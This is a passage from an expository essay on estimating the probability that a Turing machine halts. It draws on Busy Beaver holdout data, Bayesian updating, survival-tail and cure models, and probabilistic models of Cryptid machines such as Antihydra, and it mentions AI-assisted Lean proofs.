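The colleague's machine does halt, and a forecaster who had followed these updates would have ended up expecting it to.

We must calculate each likelihood ratio only from machines that earlier deciders failed to settle. If we ran the n-gram decider again with the same settings, it would certainly fail again, so the ratio would be 1 and the credence should stay at 0.027. Multiplying the odds by 900 a second time would wrongly raise the credence to 0.96. Treating two different deciders as independent when they recognise mostly the same behaviour causes a milder form of this error.

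The example also relies on knowing the status of every five-state machine, which nobody did before 2024. For a class that isn't fully settled, we have to estimate the ratios from the settled cases. A decider that settles 99.9% of the five-state machines that run forever may do much worse on larger machines, and its failure to settle a machine would then be weaker evidence that the machine halts.

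### The six-state holdouts

The six-state machines give us a chance to test how well the five-state figures carry over. BusyBeaverWiki publishes dated lists of the holdouts:

| Date | Six-state holdouts |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2025 | 1,416 |
| 28 February 2026 | 1,214 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,094 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 1,094 for August, but the list of that length dates from June. The lists count a group of machines as one if settling one of them would settle the others, so part of the decline comes from finding more of these links. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the 608 holdouts were 1,303 machines when counted separately.

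Better deciders and individual proofs both contributed to the decline. In the second half of November 2025, a new finite-automata method removed 88 machines from the list and individual proofs removed another 30, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025).

AI has played a growing part since then. In August 2026, mxdys used a language model to write proofs for 20 holdouts, according to BusyBeaverWiki's August *TMBR* (2026). The model also found settings that let existing deciders settle 10 more. BusyBeaverWiki's September *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's faster progress to AI solvers. On the separate list of two-state, five-symbol machines, GPT-6 and a system called Aristotle produced 22 proofs in Lean. A check in Rocq confirmed all of them by 3 November, leaving 37 holdouts.

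The newsletters also allow a rough estimate of how many of the recently settled six-state machines halt:

| Month in 2026 | Holdouts removed from the list | Machines reported to halt |
|---|---|---|
| July | 30 | 1 |
| August | 65 | 8 |
| September | 202 | 1 |

That makes 10 in 297, or about 3%. The estimate is rough, because a machine reported in one month may leave the list in another, one of the August reports was informal, and the July and September issues were still drafts. But it is far below the 70% for five-state machines that got past the repeated-word stage. The standard deciders evidently leave many more six-state machines that run forever undecided, including some, such as Antihydra, whose behavior depends on hard problems in arithmetic.

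For a six-state holdout, 3% is a much better starting estimate than 70%, although the machines settled so far may differ from the rest. The monthly figures range from 0.5% to 12%, so the 3% estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

### A machine for the Riemann hypothesis

Sometimes the proof that settles a machine comes from a different field altogether. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes a machine with 5,372 states that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. It relies on a statement about whole numbers that is equivalent to the hypothesis. For every n from 1 upwards,

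(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³.

δ(n) is the product, over every m below n, of the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to m. For n = 4 these multiples are 1, 2 and 6, so δ(4) = 12. The fractions add up to about 3.10, so the left side is (3.10 − 8)², or about 24, well below the 2,304 on the right. A program can test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first n for which the inequality fails.

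Later programmers built much smaller machines for the same question. Blanchard and colleagues cite one with 744 states. BusyBeaverWiki reports that Joseph M. Shunia published a preprint on 23 September 2026 presenting one with 120 states.

Testing this inequality with a program would have taught us very little. For n = 10, the sum already has about 460 trillion terms. A computer adding a billion fractions a second would need about five days for that case and about 37 years for n = 11.

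The long history of failed proofs was not strong evidence either. Suppose that in 1859, when Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, someone had given it a credence of 0.99, and thought that if it was true, mathematicians had an even chance of proving it within 150 years. The lack of a proof by 2009 would then be twice as likely if the hypothesis was false, which raises the credence that the machine halts from 0.01 to only about 0.02. Failed searches for a counterexample would lower it again.

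Alpöge's proof of 20 November 2026 changed this at once. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the file. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem.

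Shunia's machine therefore runs forever. The remaining doubt is about the machine's table, which the Lean check did not cover. A mistake in one of its 240 entries could make the machine halt for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Our credence that it halts should equal the chance of such a mistake, which is small but not zero.

The same reasoning applies to a program Shawn Ligocki wrote in May 2026, described in that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). It halts if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample, so Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s shows that it runs forever.

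No amount of running the 120-state machine could have replaced the proof. Only a run of BB(120) steps would have been conclusive, and nobody could have established the value of BB(120) without first determining whether this machine halts.

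## Running the program and updating as it keeps going

When no decider can settle whether a program halts, we can run it. If it halts, we have our answer. If it is still running after t steps, we should lower our credence that it will ever halt, by an amount that depends on how long halting programs tend to take.

Let h be our credence before the run, and let S(t) be the survival function, which is the share of halting programs that are still running after t steps. A program that runs forever will certainly still be running at step t, while a program that halts will still be running with probability S(t). Bayes' theorem then gives

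credence after t steps without halting = hS(t) / (hS(t) + 1 − h).

A run of t steps without a halt multiplies the odds of halting by S(t), just as a failed decider multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. Extending the run from t₁ to t₂ steps without a halt multiplies the odds by a further S(t₂)/S(t₁). On Calude and Stay's toy machine, six of the eight programs halt and four of those six are still running at step 5, so h = 3/4 and S(5) = 2/3. The formula then gives a 2/3 probability of halting, the same as direct counting.

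As with deciders, we must calculate S only from halting programs that the earlier checks failed to settle. Our colleague's five-state machine had a credence of 0.70 at this stage, because 183 of the 260 machines left on the list halt and 77 run forever. Suppose we run it for 47,176,869 steps and it does not halt. By then 182 of the 183 halting machines would have stopped, so S is 1/183 and the credence is 1/78, or about 0.013. On the next step the machine halts and the credence rises to 1. The earlier credence was still correct for someone who knew only that the machine was one of the 78 that run that long, since only one of those halts.

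### The expected change is zero

Before the run, the probability that the program halts within t steps is h(1 − S(t)), and in that case our credence becomes 1. Otherwise it falls to the value given by the formula. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

h(1 − S(t)) + (hS(t) + 1 − h) × hS(t) / (hS(t) + 1 − h) = h(1 − S(t)) + hS(t) = h.

Tomorrow's run will probably lower our credence that the program halts by a small amount, but there is a small chance that the program halts and our credence jumps to 1. Weighted by their probabilities, these two changes exactly cancel. If we expect tomorrow's run to lower our credence on average, our credence is already too high and we should lower it today.

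### The tail decides the answer

The formula needs a value for S(t) at large t, the "tail" of the survival function. Suppose h = 0.5, and compare three possible tails:

| Survival function | Credence after 100 steps | After 10⁴ steps | After 10⁸ steps | Steps until credence is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 1,000 steps, e^(−t/1000) | 0.475 | 0.00005 | below 10^(−43,000) | about 4,600 |
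| t^(−1/2) | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | about 9,800 |
| 1/(1 + log₁₀ t) | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.10 | 10⁹⁸ |

With the exponential tail, a halting program has the same chance of stopping at every step, so a long run without a halt is overwhelming evidence that the program runs forever. Some halting programs take much longer under the logarithmic tail, so the credence that the program will halt is still 0.10 after 100 million steps without a halt.

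The starting probability h matters much less than the choice of tail. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds of halting by 9, whereas replacing the exponential tail with the logarithmic one multiplies the odds at 10⁴ steps by about 4,400.

The tail also determines how much we learn by extending a long run. Suppose a six-state holdout has run for 10¹² steps, we give it a 0.03 probability of halting, and we continue to 10¹³ steps. If it still hasn't halted, that probability falls to about 0.01 with the t^(−1/2) tail but only to 0.028 with the logarithmic one.

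### Cure models

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a treatment cures some patients and the rest will eventually relapse. Their standard tool is the mixture cure model, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces to Boag (1949) and to Berkson and Gage (1952). Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it as

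S_all(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t).

Here S_all(t) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time t, p is the share who are not cured, and S_u is their survival function. In our problem, a program that runs forever corresponds to a cured patient, p to h, and S_u to S. The tutorial describes a check by Selukar and Othus that divides S_u by S_all at the end of a study and requires the result to be below 0.05. Multiplying that ratio by p gives our updated credence.

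Short runs cannot reveal h, the share of programs that eventually halt. Suppose we run 1,000 programs for 10,000 steps each, and 400 halt. The true h could be 0.4, if every halting program has already stopped, or 1, if the other 600 just need more time. Any h in that range can fit the data equally well, and it implies a credence of (h − 0.4)/0.6 that a program still running will halt, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Testing more programs would not help if we stopped every run at 10,000 steps.

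Maller and Zhou showed in 1992 that the estimate of the uncured share converges to the true value as the number of patients grows, provided that the study lasts at least as long as the longest possible time to relapse (recounted in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, 2024). Mudunkotuwa and colleagues add that this condition is also necessary. For n-state Turing machines, the longest possible time to halt is BB(n), so running the machines long enough is feasible with five states but not with six.

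Doctors rarely know the longest time to relapse either, so they look for a plateau, a long period at the end of a study in which nobody relapses. In a leukaemia trial that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse, about seven years of follow-up ended with more than a year without an event. When they cut the same data off at one year, the plateau disappeared. They also cite Othus and colleagues, who compared earlier and later data from six cancer trials. The early estimates of average survival were sometimes far from the later ones, and there was no way to predict whether they would be too high or too low.

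Medical knowledge can make a plateau more convincing. Doctors usually consider leukaemia patients cured after five years because later relapses are uncommon, but no such rule can exist for programs in general.

### No computable time limit works for every program

There are 2^N programs of N bits. Suppose we could compute, for every N, a time limit after which less than a fraction 2^(−N) of them halt. That is fewer than one program, so none would halt after the limit. We could then determine whether any N-bit program halts by running it up to the limit. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so we can't compute such a limit for every N.

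A similar argument shows that no computable upper bound on the tail can fall towards 0. Let every program p have a positive, computable weight w(p), with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a computable function g(t) falls towards 0 and is never smaller than the total weight of the programs that halt after step t. To find out whether p halts, we could look for a t at which g(t) is below w(p), and run p for t steps. If p halted later than that, the total weight of the programs halting after step t would be at least w(p), and so greater than g(t), which contradicts our assumption. A program still running after t steps would therefore run forever, and we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

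If a population includes every program, its true tail must at some point rise above every computable curve that falls to 0, including the exponential, t^(−1/2) and logarithmic curves. A narrower class, such as the five-state machines, can still have a computable tail.

Accepting a larger error does not remove the difficulty. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that for any optimal machine there is a fixed share ε such that, for every computable time limit, there are infinitely many program lengths at which more than a share ε of the programs up to that length halt only after the limit.

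Let B(k) be the longest running time of any halting program of up to k bits. To reduce the programs that haven't halted yet but eventually will to a 2^(−k) share of all programs of up to n bits, we must run them all for about B(k) steps, apart from small corrections to k. Halving that share takes about B(k + 1) steps, and B eventually grows faster than any computable function.

### "Most programs stop quickly or never halt"

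The title of Calude and Stay's paper seems to contradict all this. Their best argument starts from the fact that halting times have short descriptions. Adding a step counter to any N-bit program that halts makes it c bits longer and lets it print the number of steps the original took, so the original's halting time has a description of about N + c bits.

Most large numbers have no description much shorter than themselves. For example, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all 1,000-bit strings has a description shorter than 900 bits. Calude and Stay call a time algorithmically random if it cannot be compressed much. They prove that an N-bit program still running at step 2^(2N+2c+1) cannot halt at any later algorithmically random time.

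They also show that possible halting times become rare. The share of times at which an N-bit program could halt drops below 2^(−k) once the run is longer than both a computable threshold for N and 2^(2 + 5 × 2^k) steps. For k = 10, the second bound is about 10^1,542 steps. *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) extended the result on compressible halting times to a more general setting and showed that the cut-off cannot be improved significantly.

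But the theorem is about the share of times, and we need the share of programs. There are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they have at most 2^N different halting times. Those would be a vanishing share of all times even if every program halted. A program that counts to 10^1,000 and stops is certain to halt, even though its halting time is very compressible.

Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over runtimes to get a probability of halting. In their main example, the probability of time i is proportional to 2^(−i) divided by the number of steps the ith program takes to halt. It is 0 if that program never halts. They prove that if a program is still running at a time T greater than k plus a constant, the probability that it ever halts is below 2^(−k).

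For an error of one in a million, k is 20, so the theorem requires only about 20 steps plus a constant, even for a program a million bits long. This is possible because the time is chosen at random, independently of the program we are running. The theorem bounds the chance that this random time is later than T, and the factor 2^(−i) makes large values extremely unlikely. In our notation, this amounts to assuming a tail lighter than about 2^(−t), so the result is no better supported than that assumption.

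Calude and Stay defend the assumption by pointing out that long times are rare under any distribution, so the choice of distribution hardly matters in the limit. All three tails in our table do fall to 0. But a forecaster has to stop at some finite time, and at 10⁸ steps the three tails give credences ranging from practically 0 to 0.10.

They acknowledge other weaknesses in the method. Anyone can build a universal machine on which a chosen program is one bit long, or one that takes an enormous number of steps to simulate each step of the original, so a threshold based on program length is meaningful only for an "honest" machine. The length-based version of the threshold is also far too large to use. They cite a 3,484-bit program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, for which 2^(2N+2c+1) is more than 10^2,000 steps.

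### D'Abramo's Bayesian argument

Germano D'Abramo tried to derive the tail from the length of the program. In a first version, *Asymptotic behaviour of Turing Machines* (D'Abramo, 2005), he argued that an n-bit program halts at exactly step t with probability less than about 2^(n+1)/t. He then used the same figure as a bound on the probability of halting at step t or later. That doesn't follow, because the sum 1/t + 1/(t + 1) + 1/(t + 2) + … grows without limit.

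D'Abramo (2006), in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, replaced this with a more careful argument:

1. Add a step counter to a k-bit program, so that if it halts it prints its runtime as a string of bits.
2. Of all the strings of m bits, only a share of about 2^(k−m) can have a shortest description of k bits, because there are only 2^k such descriptions.
3. Treat that share as the relative probability that the k-bit program prints a string of m bits, and use Bayes' theorem to turn it into a distribution over m.
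4. The probability that the output has m bits or more is then about 2^(k−m).

Taking m = k + 50 gives a probability of about 2^(−50), or one in 10¹⁵. D'Abramo concludes that a k-bit program that halts will almost certainly do so within 2^(k+51) steps.

This proposal is more reasonable than a limit of 20 steps. It allows longer programs more time, and its tail is roughly 2^k/t, much heavier than an exponential one. The limit is also long enough for the five-state machines that halt. A 28-bit number can identify any machine on the list of 181 million, so the limit is at least 2⁷⁹ steps, and the champion (the machine that runs longest before halting) needs fewer than 2²⁶.

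Step 3 is the weak point. Counting limits the share of m-bit strings that k-bit programs can print, but it does not determine how long a typical k-bit program's output is. If every k-bit program printed a string of 10^k bits, the limit in step 2 would still hold.

D'Abramo gives a counterexample himself. A program of about log₂ n + c bits can contain the number n, calculate 2^(n+1) − 2, count up to it and stop. If n is 1,000 and c is assumed to be 100, the program has 110 bits. His limit is then 2^161 steps, but the program runs for about 2^1,001. The formula gives a probability of at most about 2^(−891) to a halt that is certain to happen.

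D'Abramo replies that a probabilistic method doesn't apply when reading the code already gives the answer. This is fair for a single program we have read, but the same problem arises when we choose a program at random and don't read it. On Calude and Stay's universal machine, i zeros and a 1 select the ith machine from a list. For some i, that machine takes an input of m bits, counts to 2^(2^m) and halts. As before, the programs that select it make up a share of 2^(−(i+1)) of all N-bit programs. When N is large, these programs all halt, but only after far more than 2^(N+51) steps.

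The share of random programs that halt after D'Abramo's limit therefore never falls below 2^(−(i+1)). If he raised the limit to 2^(N+1,000) steps, he could claim an error of about 2^(−1,000), but the true error would still be at least 2^(−(i+1)) for large N.

Like Calude and Stay, D'Abramo accepts that the limit has little practical use. For a 50-bit program, the limit is 2¹⁰¹ steps, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 80 trillion years.

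### Measuring the tail with a sample

A third approach is to estimate the tail from programs that have halted. Calude and Dumitrescu's earlier method ran a program up to a high quantile of an assumed runtime distribution. In *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, they concede that the choice of distribution can be subjective and hard to justify, so their new method uses a sample of real runtimes instead. It has three settings: ε, the largest acceptable share of halting programs that the method gets wrong; λ, a margin for sampling error, which must be smaller than ε; and δ, the acceptable chance that the sample is misleading.

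The method works as follows:

1. Draw N halting programs at random, where N is at least ln(1/δ)/(2λ²).
2. Run each one until it halts, and sort the runtimes from shortest to longest.
3. Set the time limit T to the runtime at position N(1 − ε + λ), rounded up.
4. Run any new program for T steps, and declare that it never halts if it is still running.

With ε = 0.005, λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the sample needs about 2.3 million programs, and T is the runtime 99.6% of the way up the list. With probability at least 0.99, no more than 0.5% of halting programs run past T. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the tail and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

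This does not conflict with the impossibility proofs, because the method assumes that we can draw halting programs at random from the right population. In practice, we find halting programs by running programs until they stop. The sample therefore misses any that run longer than we are willing to wait, and those are the ones that make the tail heavy. One of Calude and Dumitrescu's variants collects whatever programs halt within a fixed amount of computing time. This makes sampling feasible but excludes slow programs, so T may be much too low.

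The guarantee also limits only S(T), the chance that a halting program is still running at T. We want the chance that a program still running at T will halt, which depends on h as well. With S(T) = 0.005, our update formula gives 0.0018 if h is 0.267, but 0.33 if h is 0.99. In the second case, a third of the programs that the method classifies as running forever would halt.

We also can't learn much about very rare late halts from sampling, because the required sample grows as 1/λ² and λ must be smaller than ε. To match D'Abramo's error of 2^(−50) with δ = 0.01, we would need about 3 × 10³⁰ halting programs.

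### How heavy real tails are

The Busy Beaver champions provide direct evidence about the tail. Each is the slowest of a known number of halting machines, so S(t) just before it halts is 1 divided by that number. The last column gives the mean runtime that an exponential tail would need to match this value.

| States | Halting machines on the short list | Longest run (steps) | Mean of matching exponential (steps) |
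|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,772 | 21 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 249,693 | 107 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 48,379,894 | 47,176,870 | 2.7 million |

Extrapolating from three- and four-state machines would have given a completely wrong answer for five-state machines. No exponential tail fits the five-state machines anyway, because most of those that halt do so almost at once, while a few run for millions of steps. At least 87% of those that halt do so within 130 steps, but only about 0.005% would if runtimes were exponential with a mean of 2.7 million steps.

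The tail is far heavier with six states. BusyBeaverWiki lists the longest six-state runs known at different dates: 436 steps in 1964, about 4.2 million in December 1982 and about 8.7 quadrillion in January 1990. The current record, which sets the lower bound on BB(6), is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, no computer could simulate such a run one step at a time, so people could establish that this machine halts only by reasoning about its behaviour.

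The six-state list has about 33 billion machines, so at least one in 33 billion of those that halt run this long. Even our logarithmic tail, 1/(1 + log₁₀ t), gives a far smaller probability at the champion's runtime, because taking the logarithm of a tower of 10s removes only one of the 10s. D'Abramo's limit is also far too low. A 35-bit number can identify any machine on the list, which gives a limit of 2⁸⁶ steps, and adding a few thousand bits for the program that runs the machine would still leave the limit far below the champion's runtime.

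### Allowing for a tail we do not know

Since we can't be sure of the tail, we can mix several candidates, as we did with uncertain sources. The mixed survival function is the average of the candidates' survival functions, weighted by their plausibility before the run. Suppose we give 99% of the weight to the exponential tail with mean 1,000 and 1% to the logarithmic one. If h is 0.5, our credence that the program will halt is about 0.0011 after 10⁸ steps, compared with less than 10^(−43,000) for the exponential alone. The heavier tail soon dominates because it is the only one under which a halting program could plausibly still be running.

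If the program never halts, this cautious credence of 0.0011 in halting adds only 0.0011 to our log score, where lower is better. If it does halt, the mixture scores 6.8 and the pure exponential scores 100,000. The mixture has the better average as long as more than about one in 90 million of the programs still running at that point eventually halt.

For runs we can actually carry out, a simpler precaution is to reserve a weight w for halting programs that take longer than any such run. S(t) then never falls below w, and our credence that the program will halt never falls below hw/(hw + 1 − h). With h = 0.5 and w = 0.01, that minimum is about 0.0099.

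The study of 1,000 programs showed why we cannot learn w by running more programs for the same time. We need programs that someone has proved either halt or run forever, such as the 297 recently settled six-state holdouts, of which about 3% turned out to halt.

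## Modelling the program's behaviour as a random process

If we do not know how heavy the tail of runtimes is, a long run without a halt is weak evidence that a program will never halt. For some programs we can estimate the probability of halting much better, because a few arithmetic rules describe exactly what they do. We treat the part of the arithmetic that shows no pattern as a series of coin flips and calculate the chance that the resulting random process ever halts.

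The mathematician John Conway called conclusions of this kind "probvious" in a 2013 article on possibly unprovable statements. As BusyBeaverWiki's *Probvious* explains, the word blends "probabilistic" and "obvious" and describes an unproved statement that looks certain on probabilistic grounds. Conway applied it to a rule that replaces 2n with 3n, 4n + 1 with 3n + 1, and 4n + 3 with 3n + 2. Starting from 8, the rule gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. Even numbers grow by half and odd numbers shrink by about a quarter. If the two are equally common, the numbers grow by an average factor of √(3/2 × 3/4), or about 1.06, per step. It is therefore probvious that the sequence goes to infinity.

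### Antihydra

Busy Beaver researchers mostly use the word for machines called Cryptids. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines a Cryptid as a machine whose behaviour is fully described by a fairly simple mathematical rule, but whose halting depends on an unsolved and presumably hard problem. According to the wiki, "simple" and "hard" are matters of judgement.

The best-known six-state Cryptid is Antihydra, which the contributor mxdys reported in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* derives its rules from its table. From step 11 onwards, the tape repeatedly returns to the same form: a row of 1s, a single 0, and a second row of 1s. Let c be the length of the first row, and let h be 4 more than the length of the second. They start at c = 0 and h = 8, and the machine then repeats these rules:

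- if h is even, add 2 to c and replace h with 3h/2;
- if h is odd and c is above 0, subtract 1 from c and replace h with (3h − 1)/2;
- if h is odd and c is 0, halt.

Antihydra therefore halts if the odd values of h ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

If h started at a random value, treating odd and even as coin flips would be exactly right. The last k binary digits of the starting value determine whether each of the first k values is odd or even, and each of the 2^k possible patterns comes from exactly one setting of those digits. For k = 2, starting values that leave remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 4 give even-even, odd-odd, even-odd and odd-even. But Antihydra always starts at 8, which is 1000 in binary with only zeros in front. The model assumes that the pattern those zeros produce looks as random as the pattern from random digits.

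Let P(n) be the probability that the machine ever halts when the counter c is at n. The next flip takes the counter to n − 1 or n + 2 with equal probability, so

P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2).

We can count a halt as reaching −1, so P(−1) = 1. Trying P(n) = rⁿ gives r³ − 2r + 1 = 0, which factors into (r − 1)(r² + r − 1) = 0. The three roots are 1, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 and about −1.618. Powers of −1.618 swing between ever larger positive and negative values, so they can't be part of a probability. The counter rises by ½ per flip on average, so a walk that starts very high almost never gets down to −1, which rules out a constant term as well. That leaves

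P(n) = r^(n+1), with r = (√5 − 1)/2.

The table applies this to the real values.

| Rule steps | h | Counter | Credence that Antihydra halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 60 | 7 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 90 | 9 | 0.008 |
| 2³⁸ | about 48 billion digits long | above 2³⁷ | about 10^(−28,723,042,565) |

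The credence rises at the fourth step, because 27 is odd and brings the counter closer to a halt.

Each rule step stands for a huge number of ordinary steps, so by rule step 2³⁸ Antihydra has taken roughly 10^(97 billion) ordinary steps. If we knew only that the machine had run that long, the logarithmic tail from the previous section would still give a credence of about 10^(−11) that it will halt. The rest of the drop in credence comes from knowing the machine's rules.

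The model has described the run well so far. Brubaker reports in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that the odd and even tallies were nearly equal after more than 270 billion rule steps. Proving that the program never halts is harder. After n rule steps, h − 1 is K × (3/2)ⁿ rounded down, where K is a constant. BusyBeaverWiki connects this to a long-standing open problem, posed by Kurt Mahler, about the fractional parts of such numbers. Even a proof that odd and even values are equally common in the long run would not show that the program runs forever, because the counter could still drop to −1 before the proportions even out. We would also need a limit on how far the tallies can drift apart along the way.

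### Machines that should halt

The same method can also predict that a program will halt. BusyBeaverWiki describes a six-state Cryptid called Lucy's Moonlight that behaves like a series of independent trials, each with the same chance q of halting. The chance of running through k trials without halting is (1 − q)^k, which shrinks to 0 as k grows, so the machine probviously halts. Under this model, the probability that it eventually halts stays at 1 no matter how many trials pass without a halt.

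If the chance of halting varies from trial to trial, the probability of never halting is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…, where qᵢ is the chance of halting at trial i. As long as no single trial is certain to halt, this product is 0 if the sum of the qᵢ is infinite and above 0 if it is finite. Whether the program has a positive probability of running forever therefore depends on how fast the chance of halting shrinks.

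We know that the five-state champion, the machine our colleague sent us, halts. As Brubaker recounts, Pascal Michel proved in 1993 that it follows a rule for updating a number x, which starts at 0. At each step, x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3, if it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3, and if it is 2, the machine halts. A third of all numbers leave remainder 2, so if the remainders were random, we would expect a halt after about three tries. The actual sequence is 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on, and the fifteenth value, 12,284, is the first to leave remainder 2.

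The model gives a probability of (2/3)¹⁴, or about 1 in 290, to a run of 14 values without a halt. We are looking at this machine because it outlasted more than 48 million others, so the long run is only weak evidence against the model. Anyone who knew the rule and trusted the model would have expected throughout the run that the machine would eventually halt, but the credence in a halt of the forecaster who only counted steps had fallen to 0.013 just before the machine stopped.

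Some models give intermediate probabilities. BusyBeaverWiki lists a six-state machine with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of becoming a translated cycler, which would run forever. It is one of 18 six-state Cryptids on the wiki's list. Random models predict that nine of the others halt and eight run forever, so the expected number that halt is about 9.4, or 52%. Among recently settled six-state holdouts, about 3% halted. Learning only that a holdout is on the list of Cryptids should therefore raise our credence that it halts from a few per cent to about a half, though people chose the machines on this list partly because their behaviour was easy to model.

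### Finding the rules automatically

All of this depends on having exact rules, which people used to find by studying tapes. In October 2026, Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the search with a pipeline that uses the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro:

1. A simulator runs the machine for 5 million steps, compresses each tape into repeated blocks, and picks out the 100 most common patterns.
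2. Gemini writes a short program that predicts how the block lengths change from one appearance of a pattern to the next.
3. If the program predicts every recorded case correctly, Gemini drafts a proof of each rule and revises it in response to its own criticism.
4. A group of Gemini agents turns the proofs into Lean. The agents may correct the rules but may not alter the machine.

In the second stage, Gemini can also start the machine on tapes that never appear in the real run. Without this, it could easily miss halting rules. In Antihydra's real run, h has never been odd when the counter was 0, so a rule guessed from that run alone would reduce the counter to −1 in that case. Starting the machine on such a tape shows that it halts instead.

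The pipeline searched 1,094 six-state holdouts and found 50 whose behaviour looked like the Collatz procedure. It produced exact rules, proved in Lean, for eleven machines that nobody had previously analysed. Most of these came from a second round, in which a research agent using the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash worked from the earlier results.

One of these machines has a tape with a copies of "11", then a 0, then b single 1s. We can rewrite its rules like this:

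| Condition | Next pair (a, b) |
|---|---|
| b even and at most 2a + 10, a above 0 | (a − b/2 + 6, 3b − 6) |
| b even and at least 2a + 16, a above 0 | (b/2 − a − 7, 6a + 33) |
| b odd and at most 2a − 3 | (a − (b + 1)/2, 3b + 6) |
| b odd and at least 2a + 3 | ((b − 1)/2 − a, 6a + 6) |
| b even, a = 0 | (b/2 − 2, 9) |
| b equal to 2a − 1, 2a + 1, 2a + 12 or 2a + 14, a above 0 | halt |

The machine starts at (0, 9) and continues to (4, 6), (7, 12), (7, 30) and (1, 75). It nearly halts at (7, 30), where it would have stopped if b had been 28.

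A rough random model suggests that such near misses become rarer. Every rule that does not halt increases 3a + b by more than b/2, and 3a + b rises from 9 to 2,382 in the first 19 moves. If b is equally likely to be any number up to 3a + b, the chance of halting at the next move is about 4 in 2,400, because only four values of b lead to a halt. If 3a + b keeps growing at the same average rate, the chances for all later moves add up to a little under 1%, and this total falls as the run continues.

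To turn this into a proof, we would have to show that b never hits one of those values in an endless sequence with no known pattern. Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every rule of a similar kind, but his result leaves open whether any of these eleven can be settled. Dos Santos and colleagues call the machines Cryptids only provisionally, because the Busy Beaver community reserves the name for machines whose arithmetic problem it considers truly hard.

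Exact rules do sometimes lead to a proof. One machine that people had studied before the pipeline reached it also has Collatz-like rules, and contributors had used a deep theorem about logarithms to prove that it runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki's September newsletter reports a formal proof that does not use that theorem.

### The presumption of independence

Treating odd and even as coin flips is one use of a more general principle. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state that if we have estimates of P(A) and P(B) but know nothing about how A and B are related, we should estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B), and revise this if we later notice a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea earlier.

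We can apply this model to the Goldbach machine. A random number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. We can split an even number near a million into two smaller numbers in about 500,000 ways. If the two parts are independent, both are prime with probability 1/(ln n)², or about 1 in 190, so we expect roughly 2,600 splits into two primes. If the splits are also independent, the chance that no split gives two primes is about e^(−2,600). The chances for all larger even numbers add up to less than 10^(−1,100), and a computer can check every smaller even number in moments.

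This kind of argument applies to much of number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the subject, and estimated that they could find a convincing probabilistic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments. The figure also measures only how often such an argument exists, and we would need to know how often the arguments are right.

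They would like a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, to make these judgements by fixed rules. A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof or gives no answer. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want its guesses to meet several conditions:

- the guess for a sum equals the sum of the guesses;
- any proof can be turned into an argument that the estimator respects;
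- irrelevant arguments, repetition and reordering change nothing;
- the guess for a product equals the product of the guesses unless some argument connects the two quantities.

They knew of no estimator that meets all of these. They do not ask for calibration or expect every good argument to improve the guess. For example, suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we know nothing else, so we guess that A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has moved our guess further from it.

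A small logic circuit shows how presuming independence can give the wrong probability. The circuit has three random input bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates outputs 1. Each gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so if the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the gates share an input and are therefore correlated.

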